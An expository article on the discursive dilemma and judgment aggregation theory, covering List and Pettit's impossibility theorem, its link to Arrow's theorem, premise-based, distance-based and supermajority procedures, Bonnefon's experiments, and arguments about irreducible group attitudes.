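The philosopher Philip Pettit noticed that the problem can arise outside law. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), he imagines employees who own their company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. Three employees can answer these questions just as the three judges answered theirs. Pettit calls the problem "discursive" because it arises whenever a group wants to base its decisions on reasons. He calls it a dilemma because nothing in it is strictly paradoxical. The group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and overrule a majority on at least one question.

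The problem arises whenever a majority accepts each of two premises but only a minority accepts both. It can therefore arise in any group of three or more people, with two or more premises. It can also arise when any one premise would be enough for the conclusion, as in the criminal appeal. There, a different minority accepts each premise, and together these minorities form a majority for the conclusion.

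With three premises, a group's majority judgements can support a conclusion that every member rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a version of the workplace example in which the employees also ask whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee answers yes to two of the three questions and no to a different one. Every premise then has a 2–1 majority, but all three employees reject the pay sacrifice. The votes follow the same pattern as Ann, Ben and Cara's votes on the park, the library and the pool, but here a fourth decision depends on them.

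A group can also become inconsistent when it votes on the questions at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Different majorities may have carried the first two votes, and too few members may have belonged to both to pass the cuts that now seem necessary. An electorate that holds a series of referendums on taxes and public services can face the same problem.

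Members can also disagree about how the questions are connected. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026), three experts consider whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration in 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. The first expert says yes to all three. The second accepts only the forecast about greenhouse gases, and the third accepts only the conditional. Majorities therefore accept that the gases will exceed that concentration and that the ocean will be ice-free if they do, but deny that it will be ice-free.

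Buchanan replied to Arrow that nobody should expect a group to be rational. That reply is harder to apply to a court, which owes the losing party an explanation. But Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, warn against demanding explanations from every group. They distinguish judgements, which can be correct or incorrect by a standard outside the person who makes them, from preferences, on which each person has the final say. Three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, and Jane cares only about the distance. Patricia thinks the bistro has the better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. The bistro is nearer, so Patricia and Jane vote for it and it wins. If the friends had voted separately on whether food or distance should decide and on which restaurant has the better food, they would have chosen the rib restaurant. Kornhauser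 and Sager think this doesn't matter, because the friends only need to know where most of them want to eat.

A referendum can record voters' preferences or their judgements, and the ballot paper usually looks the same in both cases. Residents who vote for a bridge may be saying what they want, in which case their reasons need not fit together. If they are instead judging what would be best for the town, a contradiction between the town's votes means that at least one of those votes is mistaken.

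### List and Pettit's theorem

*The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation theory* (2012) distinguishes the two problems in its title and traces the modern theory to the second. The doctrinal paradox is about choosing between two ways of reaching a verdict. The discursive dilemma is about the contradiction that results when a group votes on everything, and it leads to the more general question of whether there is a better rule than majority voting for deriving the group's judgements from those of its members.

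To answer it, List and Pettit set up a framework much like Arrow's. The agenda is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. A member's judgement set consists of the propositions she accepts. It is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation, and consistent if all the propositions in it can be true together. The rule should meet four conditions, stated here roughly in the later wording quoted in *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021).

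- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete and consistent judgement sets.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgement set is always complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap judgement sets with each other.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

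Majority voting with an odd number of members meets every condition except collective rationality. A two-thirds rule fails differently, because it may leave the group with no view on a question. List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all four conditions for a group of at least two members whose agenda contains two unconnected propositions, *p* and *q*, along with "*p* and *q*".

The proof begins with systematicity, which makes the group's view on a proposition depend only on which members accept it. Anonymity then means that only the number of those members matters. The group must therefore accept both or neither of any two propositions with equally many supporters.

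Now suppose a group has an odd number of members, *n*. One accepts both *p* and *q*, one accepts only *p*, and one accepts only *q*. The remaining *n* − 3 members are split evenly between those who accept both and those who accept neither. With five members, the profile looks like this.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
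| Member 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In general, *p*, *q* and "not both" have (*n* + 1)/2 supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Rejecting them also leads to inconsistency, because completeness then requires the group to accept their negations, "not *p*", "not *q*" and "*p* and *q*".

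If *n* is even, let half the members accept *p* and the other half reject it. Then *p* and "not *p*" have equal support. The group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. This part of the proof relies on a tie, but the odd case shows that the problem arises without ties too.

The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so its conclusion also covers rules with higher or lower thresholds, and even a perverse rule by which the group accepts whatever most of its members reject. The profile doesn't require unusual people either. Suppose that in a town with 10,001 voters, 5,000 accept both propositions, 4,999 accept neither, and the other two each accept a different one. Majority voting still gives a contradiction, because each proposition has 5,001 supporters and so does the denial that both are true.

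List and Pettit regard universal domain as scarcely contestable and anonymity as compelling, but they admit that systematicity, the third condition on how the rule treats its inputs, is demanding. They ask what would happen if a rule could treat compound propositions differently from simple ones. The proof above would then no longer work, because it requires the group to treat "not both" exactly as it treats *p*.

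Kornhauser and Sager had already given a reason to doubt anonymity in 1986, when they objected to applying Arrow's conditions to courts. They argued that a court should try to find the right answer, so if one judge were infallible, it would be best to let her decide everything. This objection is good where competence is known and very unequal, but weaker in an electorate, where people disagree about which voters are competent and where equal votes also express equal standing.

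### From independence to dictatorship

Giving some members more say than others does not help the group escape if we also require unanimity preservation, a weak condition under which the group has any judgement set that all its members share. If we replace anonymity with the requirement that the rule is not a dictatorship, one can show directly that, on the contract court's agenda, only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2007) contains a general impossibility theorem based on systematicity.

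The argument resembles the proof of Arrow's theorem. A set of judges wins if the court accepts a proposition whenever exactly those judges accept it. Systematicity implies that the same sets win on every proposition. The court must accept exactly one of a proposition and its negation, so either a given set wins or the judges outside it do.

If two sets of judges win, the set of judges who belong to both also wins. Suppose the first set finds an obligation and the second finds a breach. The court then accepts both findings and must hold the defendant liable, although only the judges who belong to both sets find liability.

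Because the rule preserves unanimity, the set of all judges wins, so the empty set does not. Any set that includes a winning set also wins. Otherwise the judges outside it would win, and so would their intersection with the smaller winning set, which is empty. The winning sets therefore form an ultrafilter, like the decisive coalitions under Arrow's conditions. In a finite group, this means that one judge is a dictator.

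Independence is weaker than systematicity. It also requires the group's view on a proposition to depend only on members' views on that proposition, but it lets the pattern differ from one proposition to another. On the contract court's agenda, this allows a rule without a dictator. The court could answer yes to a question only if all three judges do, and no otherwise. It would never contradict itself, because all three judges find liability exactly when all three find both an obligation and a breach. In the example, it would find no obligation, no breach and no liability. The drawback is that the rule treats the two answers unequally, since one judge is enough for a no.

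This escape works only because the court has so few questions to answer. Suppose the law also says that the defendant must pay costs if and only if there was an obligation, a breach, or both. All three judges then think that he must pay. Under the unanimity rule, the court finds neither an obligation nor a breach, but still orders him to pay costs. No other rule that satisfies independence and unanimity preservation avoids this inconsistency, unless it copies the judgements of a single judge.

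The extra question matters because it lets a set of judges who win on one proposition win on all the others. Suppose the judges in some set G win on "there was an obligation", and every judge agrees that the defendant is not liable. Those in G find an obligation but no breach, and the others find a breach but no obligation. The court accepts the obligation because G wins on it, and denies liability because every judge does. To be consistent, it must also deny the breach, which only the judges in G deny. By independence, G also wins on "there was no breach".

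A similar step leads back from a negative finding to a positive one. If every judge agrees that the defendant must pay costs, a set of judges that wins on "there was no breach" also wins on "there was an obligation". Without the question about costs, such steps lead only from positive findings to negative ones, which is why the unanimity rule could treat the two differently. With that question, the same sets of judges win on every proposition. Independence then becomes systematicity, and the earlier argument shows that there must be a dictator.

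*Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2013) sets out the general theorem, which Dokow and Holzman had proved in full and Dietrich and List in part. It applies to agendas with two properties. The first is that the agenda is totally blocked, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. A proposition *p* conditionally entails *q* if *p* entails *q* when combined with some other propositions on the agenda that are compatible with *p* and, separately, with the falsity of *q*.

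The second property, even-number negatability, requires the agenda to contain an inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent if one removes any single proposition. Negating some even number of the set's propositions must also make it consistent. The set "obligation, breach, no liability" qualifies, because negating the first two propositions gives "no obligation, no breach, no liability", which is consistent. If the agenda has both properties, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation. If it lacks either property, some non-dictatorial rules also satisfy these conditions.

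In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) calls this the field's "canonical theorem" and gives three versions of it. Nehring and Puppe's earlier version omits the second property but requires that additional support for a proposition never turn its acceptance into rejection.

Many familiar examples, including the experts' judgements about the Arctic, are not totally blocked, so a group can risk contradiction under majority voting without being forced into dictatorship. But a rule without a dictator isn't necessarily democratic. Dietrich and List point out that it can still give a few members control of the result or let one member block a decision.

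### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about judgements

List and Pettit (2004), in a companion paper also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compared their theorem with results about preferences. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* goes further and derives Arrow's theorem from a theorem about judgements. It first treats a ranking as a set of judgements of the form "*x* is better than *y*". The following table does this for the city council and its vacant lot.

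| | Park better than garage? | Garage better than school? | School better than park? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Councillor 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Condorcet's cycle is now an inconsistent set of judgements. The votes are the same as Ann, Ben and Cara's, apart from the order of the rows. Whether these votes are harmless depends only on what the columns mean.

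Arrow's conditions translate directly into conditions on judgements about propositions of the form "*x* is better than *y*". An ordering without ties is a complete and consistent set of these judgements, and his independence condition is independence for each such proposition. Weak Pareto corresponds to unanimity preservation, which together with independence implies that the group accepts whatever all its members accept.

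With three or more options, the agenda also has the two properties that force dictatorship. First, the three propositions in the table are jointly inconsistent, but negating the last two gives the consistent ranking park, school, garage. Second, chains of conditional entailments connect every proposition with every other. "*a* is better than *b*" entails "*x* is better than *y*" if everyone agrees that *x* is better than *a* and *b* is better than *y*, a step called field expansion in the proof of Arrow's theorem. The derivation covers only strict preferences, whereas Arrow also allowed ties.

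On this view, Arrow's theorem is about one especially tightly connected agenda. Buchanan could say that a society has no ranking of the options and doesn't need one. But the general theorem applies to any group that must answer enough connected questions, including factual ones, and it doesn't involve social welfare or utility.

The logical connections between judgements can also come from "must", rather than from words such as "and" and "or" or from the logic of rankings. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) consider groups that judge only what must be the case. In modal logic, "it must be that *p*" is true in a situation if *p* is true in every situation reachable from it in one step, and "it must be that it must be that *p*" is true if *p* is true in every situation reachable in two.

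In a small instance of their model, four possible situations form a ring. Adding one "must" at a time produces the claims that *p* is true in situations 1 and 2, in 2 and 3, in 3 and 4, and in 4 and 1. Suppose one member accepts all four claims, another only the first, and another only the third. Majorities accept the first and third claims, which together imply that *p* is true in all four situations, but a majority rejects the second. Nagai and Ono prove that on a family of such rings, every rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically is a dictatorship.

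### Estimates with many possible values

Many collective judgements are numbers, such as a panel's economic forecasts, and these can also contradict each other. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's GDP per worker, number of workers and total GDP for a future year. All three agree that the first figure times the second equals the third.

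| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures fit the equation, but the panel's medians do not. The median estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, whereas the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The reason is the same as in the court. Expert 3 gave the median estimates of productivity and employment, but Expert 1 gave the median estimate of GDP. Majority voting is a special case of taking the median. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority's verdict.

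Averages fail for a different reason. Multiplying the average estimates of productivity and employment gives a GDP of 3,090 billion, about 74 billion more than the average estimate of GDP. The average of the products *xᵢyᵢ* equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the average of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*). The averages therefore fit the equation only if the covariance is zero. Here it is about −74, because the expert with the lowest estimate of productivity has by far the highest estimate of employment.

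Dietrich and List prove a theorem for such problems. They keep universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity, apply independence to each variable, and add two conditions. Pairwise neutrality applies when a group is divided into two camps, each with its own complete set of estimates. If one camp prevails, it must also prevail if the camps exchange estimates. Reinforcement monotonicity requires that the group's estimates stay the same if a member adopts them as her own.

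No rule meets all six conditions if some combination of values for three or more variables is impossible but becomes possible when any one of the values is dropped. The figures 106 thousand, 26 million and 2,900 billion, for example, cannot all be true, but any two of them can. The theorem also covers panels that disagree about the equation itself, because one can add the choice of equation as a further variable.

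Averaging violates the last condition. If two experts say 10 and two say 20, the average is 15, but if one of the experts who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises to 16.25. Dietrich and List concede that this hardly seems a good reason to reject averaging. When one variable is the sum of two others, averages always add up correctly, and averaging meets the other five conditions.

They also ask why the panel's estimate of GDP should depend only on the experts' estimates of GDP, when the experts' views on productivity and employment are obviously relevant. This makes independence look like the natural condition to give up, and many procedures for restoring consistency do drop it. Dietrich and List argue for keeping it mainly because, without it, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their views.

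Under favourable conditions, large groups would rarely face the problem. Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. In their version, each member must have a better than even chance of not overestimating a variable, and likewise of not underestimating it. If members are also independent and equally reliable, the median for each variable is almost certain to be correct in a large enough group. Since the true values satisfy the equation, the chance of inconsistent medians falls towards zero. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Independence is especially doubtful in an electorate, because voters who rely on the same few sources tend to make the same mistakes.

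## Procedures that restore consistency

The contract court must give a verdict even though its majorities contradict each other. Only Judge 1 finds the defendant liable, because Judge 2 denies the breach and Judge 3 denies the obligation. By List and Pettit's theorem, any procedure that rules out such contradictions must violate universal domain, anonymity, systematicity or part of collective rationality. Procedures differ in which condition they violate and in whose opinion prevails.

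### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on the obligation and the breach, and the law then makes the defendant liable. The court agrees with Judge 1 on every question, although the other two judges think the defendant should win. The procedure gives up systematicity, because the judges' opinions on liability do not affect the court's answer to that question.

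Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins 2–1. This too gives up systematicity, and it also gives up completeness, since the court takes no view on the obligation or the breach. The judges can't simply adopt the majority findings on those two questions, because together they imply liability. As Moen points out, they would need a further rule for choosing which premise to reject. Judge 2 would say that there was no breach and Judge 3 that there was no contract, so the defendant wins without any reason that the court as a whole accepts.

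The premise-based procedure only works if the members agree on what the premises are. In a court, legal doctrine settles this. List and Pettit note that elsewhere, one person's conclusion may be another's premise. A councillor may be more certain that a town can't afford a swimming pool than of any figure in the budget, and may doubt the figures because they imply that it can.

If there is a correct answer, one can also ask which procedure finds it more often. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger's *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* makes this comparison for several methods. Suppose each of three judges has a 70% chance of being right about the obligation and a 70% chance of being right about the breach, all independently. If the defendant is in fact liable, a majority vote on each premise will find him liable about 61% of the time, and a majority vote on the conclusion about 49% of the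 time. But if there was an obligation and no breach, voting on the premises will wrongly hold him liable about 17% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 11%. The choice of procedure therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to clear a liable defendant or to hold liable one who is not.

### Voting in a fixed order

The judges can also take the three questions one at a time and treat earlier results as binding. If they leave liability until last, they get the premise-based result. If they leave the breach until last, they will already have found an obligation but no liability, so they must deny the breach, as Judge 2 does. If they leave the obligation until last, they must deny the obligation, as Judge 3 does. Each judge's complete set of opinions prevails under two of the six possible orders. The court always has reasons for its verdict, but whoever sets the order of the questions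 can choose both.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) gives a political example. Each of three members of a government wants to raise spending on a different two of three items: education, health care and defence. None wants to raise taxes, but all agree that raising spending on all three items would require a tax rise. If they vote on taxes first, they unanimously reject a rise. They then approve more money for education and health care, and must refuse it for defence, even though two of the three members want it. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three spending increases and must then raise taxes, which nobody wants.

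List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers to a question exactly when some of the initial opinions imply one answer and others imply the opposite. This can happen to one person. List imagines a man who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, which he thinks rules out compulsory national service. The man is also inclined to believe that such service reduces crime, which he thinks justifies it. Whether he ends up for or against national service depends on which thought he starts with. He can avoid this by making his beliefs consistent. The three members of the government already have consistent beliefs, so none of them has an inconsistency to correct.

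A group can still have good reasons to let earlier decisions bind later ones. List mentions legal precedent, the cost of reversing a decision, and the credibility a government loses when it breaks a commitment. These reasons support keeping a decision once it is made, but they don't determine which question the group should take first.

### A conclusion that every member rejects

The tax rise shows that a group can commit itself to something all its members oppose. The employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise for protection against electrocution can do the same. In the version with three premises, each premise has a 2–1 majority but nobody accepts all three. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes how the chair of a meeting might take a show of hands on each premise and derive the decision from the results. The employees then give up their pay rise, against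 the judgement of every one of them. This doesn't violate unanimity preservation, since they disagree about the premises.

The result can be defended on the grounds that each employee has only one reason for refusing, which the other two reject. The first, for example, opposes the pay sacrifice only because she thinks the protection won't work, and her colleagues think it will. But all three employees also agree that at least one premise is false, and this is evidence too. Suppose an outsider thinks each premise is as likely to be true as false, and that each employee has a 70% chance of being right about it, all independently. After three 2–1 votes, the outsider should be 70% confident in each premise but only 34% confident that all three are true (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so approving the pay sacrifice would usually be wrong.

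### The nearest consistent view

Distance-based rules select the consistent set of answers that is closest, in total, to the answers the members gave, without requiring the members to decide which questions come first. Distance is usually measured by the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ. In the court example, the law allows four sets of answers.

| Possible view of the court | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Total |
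|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Obligation, no breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No obligation, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No obligation, no breach, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three sets are the judges' own, and they tie. The rule excludes only the view that there was neither an obligation nor a breach, which no judge holds. Moen writes that the distance-based rule agrees with the premise-based procedure in an example with the same pattern of votes, but the totals tie in that example too.

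In larger courts the rule often selects a single outcome. The total distance is the number of individual answers that the court overrules, so when the majorities for the two premises clash with the majority against liability, the rule overrules the narrowest of the three majorities. Suppose three of seven judges find both an obligation and a breach, two find only an obligation and two find only a breach. The premises pass 5–2 and liability fails 4–3, so the court holds the defendant liable. Among the employees, the narrowest majorities are the 2–1 votes on the premises, so the rule rejects one premise, with a tie over which, and never imposes the pay sacrifice that all three oppose. Split Cycle deals with majority cycles in a similar way.

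The rule gives up systematicity, because the court's answer on the breach can depend on how large the majorities on the other questions are. It came from research on belief merging, which studies how to combine conflicting bodies of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, applying that field's methods to group judgements gave theorists a wider class of procedures. Pigozzi (2006) applied them to cases like the court's in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*. Minimising distance also yields more familiar methods. Dietrich and List note that when an odd number of people estimate a single quantity, the median has the smallest total distance from their estimates, and the average has the smallest total squared distance.

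### Supermajorities, alignment and authority

A group can also avoid contradictions by accepting fewer propositions. List and Pettit state a theorem for groups that vote on *k* propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members do, it never contradicts itself. For each proposition the group accepts, fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject it. Since the group accepts at most *k* propositions, those who reject at least one of them can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and since her opinions are consistent, so are the group's.

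With three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds. Exactly two-thirds would not be enough, because each of the court's contradictory answers has that much support. Three judges must therefore be unanimous, and since they are not unanimous on any question, the court reaches no view. In practice the plaintiff then gets no compensation, so the lack of a view favours the defendant. The threshold also rises quickly with the number of connected questions. A political party with twenty connected propositions in its programme would need more than 95% support for each.

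Even when the premises meet the threshold, the group may fail to decide the question it most needs to answer. Suppose four of ten judges find both an obligation and a breach, three find only an obligation and three find only a breach. Each premise has seven supporters, which is just enough. But only four judges find liability and only six deny it, so neither side meets the threshold and the court reaches no verdict. The court could accept whatever its findings imply, as List and Pettit suggest, but it would then hold the defendant liable against the opinion of six judges and would have given up systematicity after all.

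Sometimes a group can keep simple majority voting because its members disagree in an orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that this works if the members can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. This condition is a counterpart to single-peaked preferences. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's opinions are the same as hers and are consistent.

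The contract judges can't form such a line. The judge in the middle must never be alone in her opinion, but Judge 1 is alone in finding liability, Judge 2 in denying the breach and Judge 3 in denying the obligation. If Judge 3 also denied the breach, the judges could stand in the order 1, 2, 3, and the court would adopt Judge 2's view. Majority voting can therefore give consistent results if the group gives up universal domain, but the group can't make its members hold opinions that line up. Discussion may help, but in later work that Moen cites, List and Pettit doubt that even expert panels will reliably line up after deliberating.

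The last condition a group can give up is anonymity. The group may let one person decide everything, or only how to resolve a contradiction. List and Pettit think that company directors often have this authority, subject to revolt by the shareholders. A presiding judge with the same power could choose which of the three majorities to overrule, and her colleagues would have less say than she does.

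### Straw votes and revision

According to Moen, Pettit himself prefers a procedure with no fixed priorities. The members take a straw vote on each question, and if the results conflict, they discuss the conflict and vote again on what to revise. In the contract court, each judge will probably propose revising the result on which the others outvoted her, so each of the three proposals gets one vote. To break the tie, at least one judge must accept her second choice. Judges 2 and 3 might agree that the verdict matters most and accept the same ground for it, or one of them might come to doubt her reading of the contract. The first votes don't determine which of these happens, so two courts that start with identical votes can end with different views.

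Pettit remarks that group agents are made, not born, because majority voting can give inconsistent collective judgements even when every voter is consistent. The members therefore have to keep track of what they have decided, notice conflicts and sometimes act on a judgement that most of them reject. Pettit calls this collectivising reason, and thinks that even groups that never vote on their reasons need it, because a new decision can conflict with earlier ones. A group need not already be an agent to do this, since individuals can take each of the steps. For example, a secretary reads out last year's minutes, one member points out the conflict, and the members vote on which decision to drop. Moen goes further and interprets the second round as bargaining between individuals rather than group reasoning.

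### Which procedure people prefer

Bonnefon's *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007) reported the first experiment to ask people directly which voting procedure they preferred. Bonnefon told 1,092 people about seven company administrators who had to decide whether an employee was suited to a new post. In one version, a suitable person had to be young and speak three languages. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she spoke three languages, but only two thought she met both criteria. Participants saw all the votes and indicated on a five-point scale whether they preferred a single vote on the whole profile or separate votes on the two criteria.

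Bonnefon varied whether the post was much coveted or unwanted, and whether the second criterion was compatible with youth or, like long experience of managing teams, hard to combine with it. The table shows the share of participants who preferred separate votes, which would give the employee the post.

| | Compatible criteria | Hard to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Post nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted post | 50% | 52% |

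People were readier to vote on the criteria separately when this benefited the employee. They also tended to prefer whichever procedure they found simpler, usually the single vote. Simplicity accounted for about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for the kind of post and 0.5% for the compatibility of the criteria. But Bonnefon measured simplicity by asking the participants, and some may have called a procedure simpler because they liked it.

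A second study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), tested whether the same person would switch procedures. Bonnefon asked 260 people whether an employee was "competent and motivated", given seven experts' opinions in the same pattern. After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same table with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated" instead. The share who gave the answer that follows from separate votes fell from 61% with the positive words to 45% with the negative ones. Another 244 people judged whether an employee was "competent or motivated" when only three of the seven experts accepted each description but five accepted at least one. Here 57% followed the single vote, compared with 44% when the words were negative.

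In all four cases, more than half of the participants gave the answer that was kinder to the employee. Bonnefon suggests that they chose, perhaps without realising it, the procedure that best avoids the mistake they feared. Everyone saw the positive wording first, which may have affected their answers. The participants were also judging other people's votes and had no stake in the outcome. Still, the results count against choosing the procedure after the vote, because people who can see what outcome each procedure would give seem to let that affect which one they think is right.

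### Giving reasons

The choice between voting on a decision and voting on the reasons for it matters more to an assembly that must justify its decisions than to one that only has to announce them. Suppose a council may license a café only if the kitchen is safe and there is enough parking. Most councillors think the kitchen is safe and most think there is enough parking, but most vote against the licence because they doubt one or the other. If the owner asks what she should change, the council can't tell her, since a majority is satisfied on each point. If the councillors had voted on the two requirements separately, she would have her licence and they could give the neighbours two reasons that most of them accept, but they would also have to defend a licence that most of them would have refused.

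Pettit pointed out in 2001 that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't settle whether the council's members should debate the requirements and then each vote on the licence, or vote on the requirements and accept what follows. There is some evidence that working through the parts of a decision helps people accept the result. Bonnefon cites a study in which juries that began with the evidence were more thorough, and more satisfied with their deliberation, than juries that began with the verdict. In an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda, people whom the group had overruled agreed more with its decision if the group had discussed the elements one by one.

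Kornhauser and Sager (2004) criticise theorists who expect a political community to be as constant and coherent as a single person, an ideal that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called integrity. The café owner's complaint doesn't depend on that ideal. She wants to know what would satisfy the people who decide on her licence. To tell her, the council needs consistent answers about her kitchen and her parking, whatever it may have said about the swimming pool.

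## The argument that group attitudes cannot be reduced to members' attitudes

When the contract court votes on the premises, it holds the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he should win. We therefore can't infer the court's view on liability from what most of its judges think about it. List and Pettit argue from cases like this that some groups have attitudes that do not reduce to those of their members, even though only the members and the way they are organised produce these attitudes.

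The argument rules out a simple way of translating claims about groups into claims about people. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who proposed such a translation in 1975. According to Quinton, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions just means that all or most industrial workers are. Translated the same way, "the court thinks the defendant is liable" would mean that all or most of the judges think so, which is false.

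### From rationality to irreducibility

One false translation does not show that every translation fails. List and Pettit gave a more general argument in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) and developed it in their book *Group Agency* (2011).

1. An agent must be rational. In particular, its beliefs on connected questions must be consistent, and complete enough for it to act.
2. Suppose a group accepts whatever all its members accept, has no dictator, and forms its view on each of several closely connected propositions only from the members' views on that proposition. Then some combinations of opinions will make its views inconsistent or incomplete.
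3. So if a group without a dictator is to be rational whatever its members think, its view on a proposition cannot always depend only on their views on that proposition.
4. If a group's attitudes reduced to its members' attitudes, its view on each proposition would depend only on their views on that proposition.
5. So the attitudes of a rational group without a dictator do not, in general, reduce to its members' attitudes.

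Step 2, the impossibility theorem, holds only for propositions that are connected closely enough. The contract court's unanimity rule avoids contradictions when the court has only three questions to answer, but not when it must also decide who pays costs. Adding a question to a group's agenda can therefore stop the group's attitudes from being reducible in the sense of step 4.

Dictators are an exception because a firm whose owner decides everything can be perfectly rational, and its attitudes are the owner's. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, explains that Pettit contrasts his view with Hobbes's, in which a crowd becomes an agent by authorising some members to speak and act for everyone. Pettit calls this a "redundant realism", since one can describe everything such a group does by describing its representatives. He also rejects a tradition he traces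 to Hegel, in which some further force brings the group to life. Step 4 has to show that a position between these two is possible.

### Proposition-wise and set-wise supervenience

List and Pettit describe that position by distinguishing two ways a group's judgements can supervene on those of its members. Under proposition-wise supervenience, the group's view on a proposition *p* cannot differ unless some member's view on *p* differs. Under set-wise supervenience, the group's judgements cannot differ unless some member's set of judgements differs, but the group's view on *p* may change because members' views on *q* change.

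Let *Jᵢ* be the set of member *i*'s judgements and *Jᵢ*(*p*) her view on *p*. Proposition-wise supervenience requires, for each proposition *p*, a function *f*ₚ such that the group's view on *p* is *f*ₚ(*J*₁(*p*), …, *Jₙ*(*p*)). Set-wise supervenience requires only that the group's whole set of judgements is *F*(*J*₁, …, *Jₙ*) for some function *F*.

The premise-based court has the second property but not the first. Suppose Judge 3, who thinks there was no valid contract, changes her mind about whether the defendant's conduct would have breached one.

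| | Judge 3 finds a breach | Judge 3 finds no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who find an obligation | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Judges who find a breach | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Judges who find the defendant liable | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Verdict under the premise-based procedure | liable | not liable |

The court has changed its verdict on liability although no judge has changed her opinion on liability.

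Such cases are a minority. In 37 of the court's 64 possible profiles, the judges' opinions on liability determine the verdict, because the defendant always loses if at least two judges think he is liable and always wins if none does. In the other 27, exactly one judge thinks he is liable, and he loses in six and wins in 21, depending on what the judges think about the obligation and the breach.

List uses this distinction to separate kinds of collective attitude. An aggregate attitude, such as the majority opinion in a poll, summarizes individual attitudes and supervenes on them proposition by proposition. Aggregate attitudes may well be inconsistent with one another, since no single agent holds them. When a group derives some of its views from its other views to keep them consistent, List thinks the results may be better seen as potential corporate attitudes, which the group might hold if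 it were an agent in its own right. The irreducibility argument concerns only this second kind. If a country holds several referendums and counts the votes on each question separately, the results are aggregate attitudes, and the argument does not rule out reducing them to the voters' answers.

### Two courts with the same judges

Two courts could have judges with the same opinions on all three questions as the judges in the original case. If one court votes on the premises and the other on the verdict, the first will hold the defendant liable and the second will find for him. Even set-wise supervenience on the judges' opinions about the case therefore fails if we compare courts with different procedures. List similarly says that aggregate attitudes supervene on individual attitudes only relative to a given aggregation rule.

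An individualist will say that the two courts differ because their judges accept different rules. As with the committee's voting rule, this acceptance can count as a fact about individuals, so we can again derive each court's verdict from facts about its judges.

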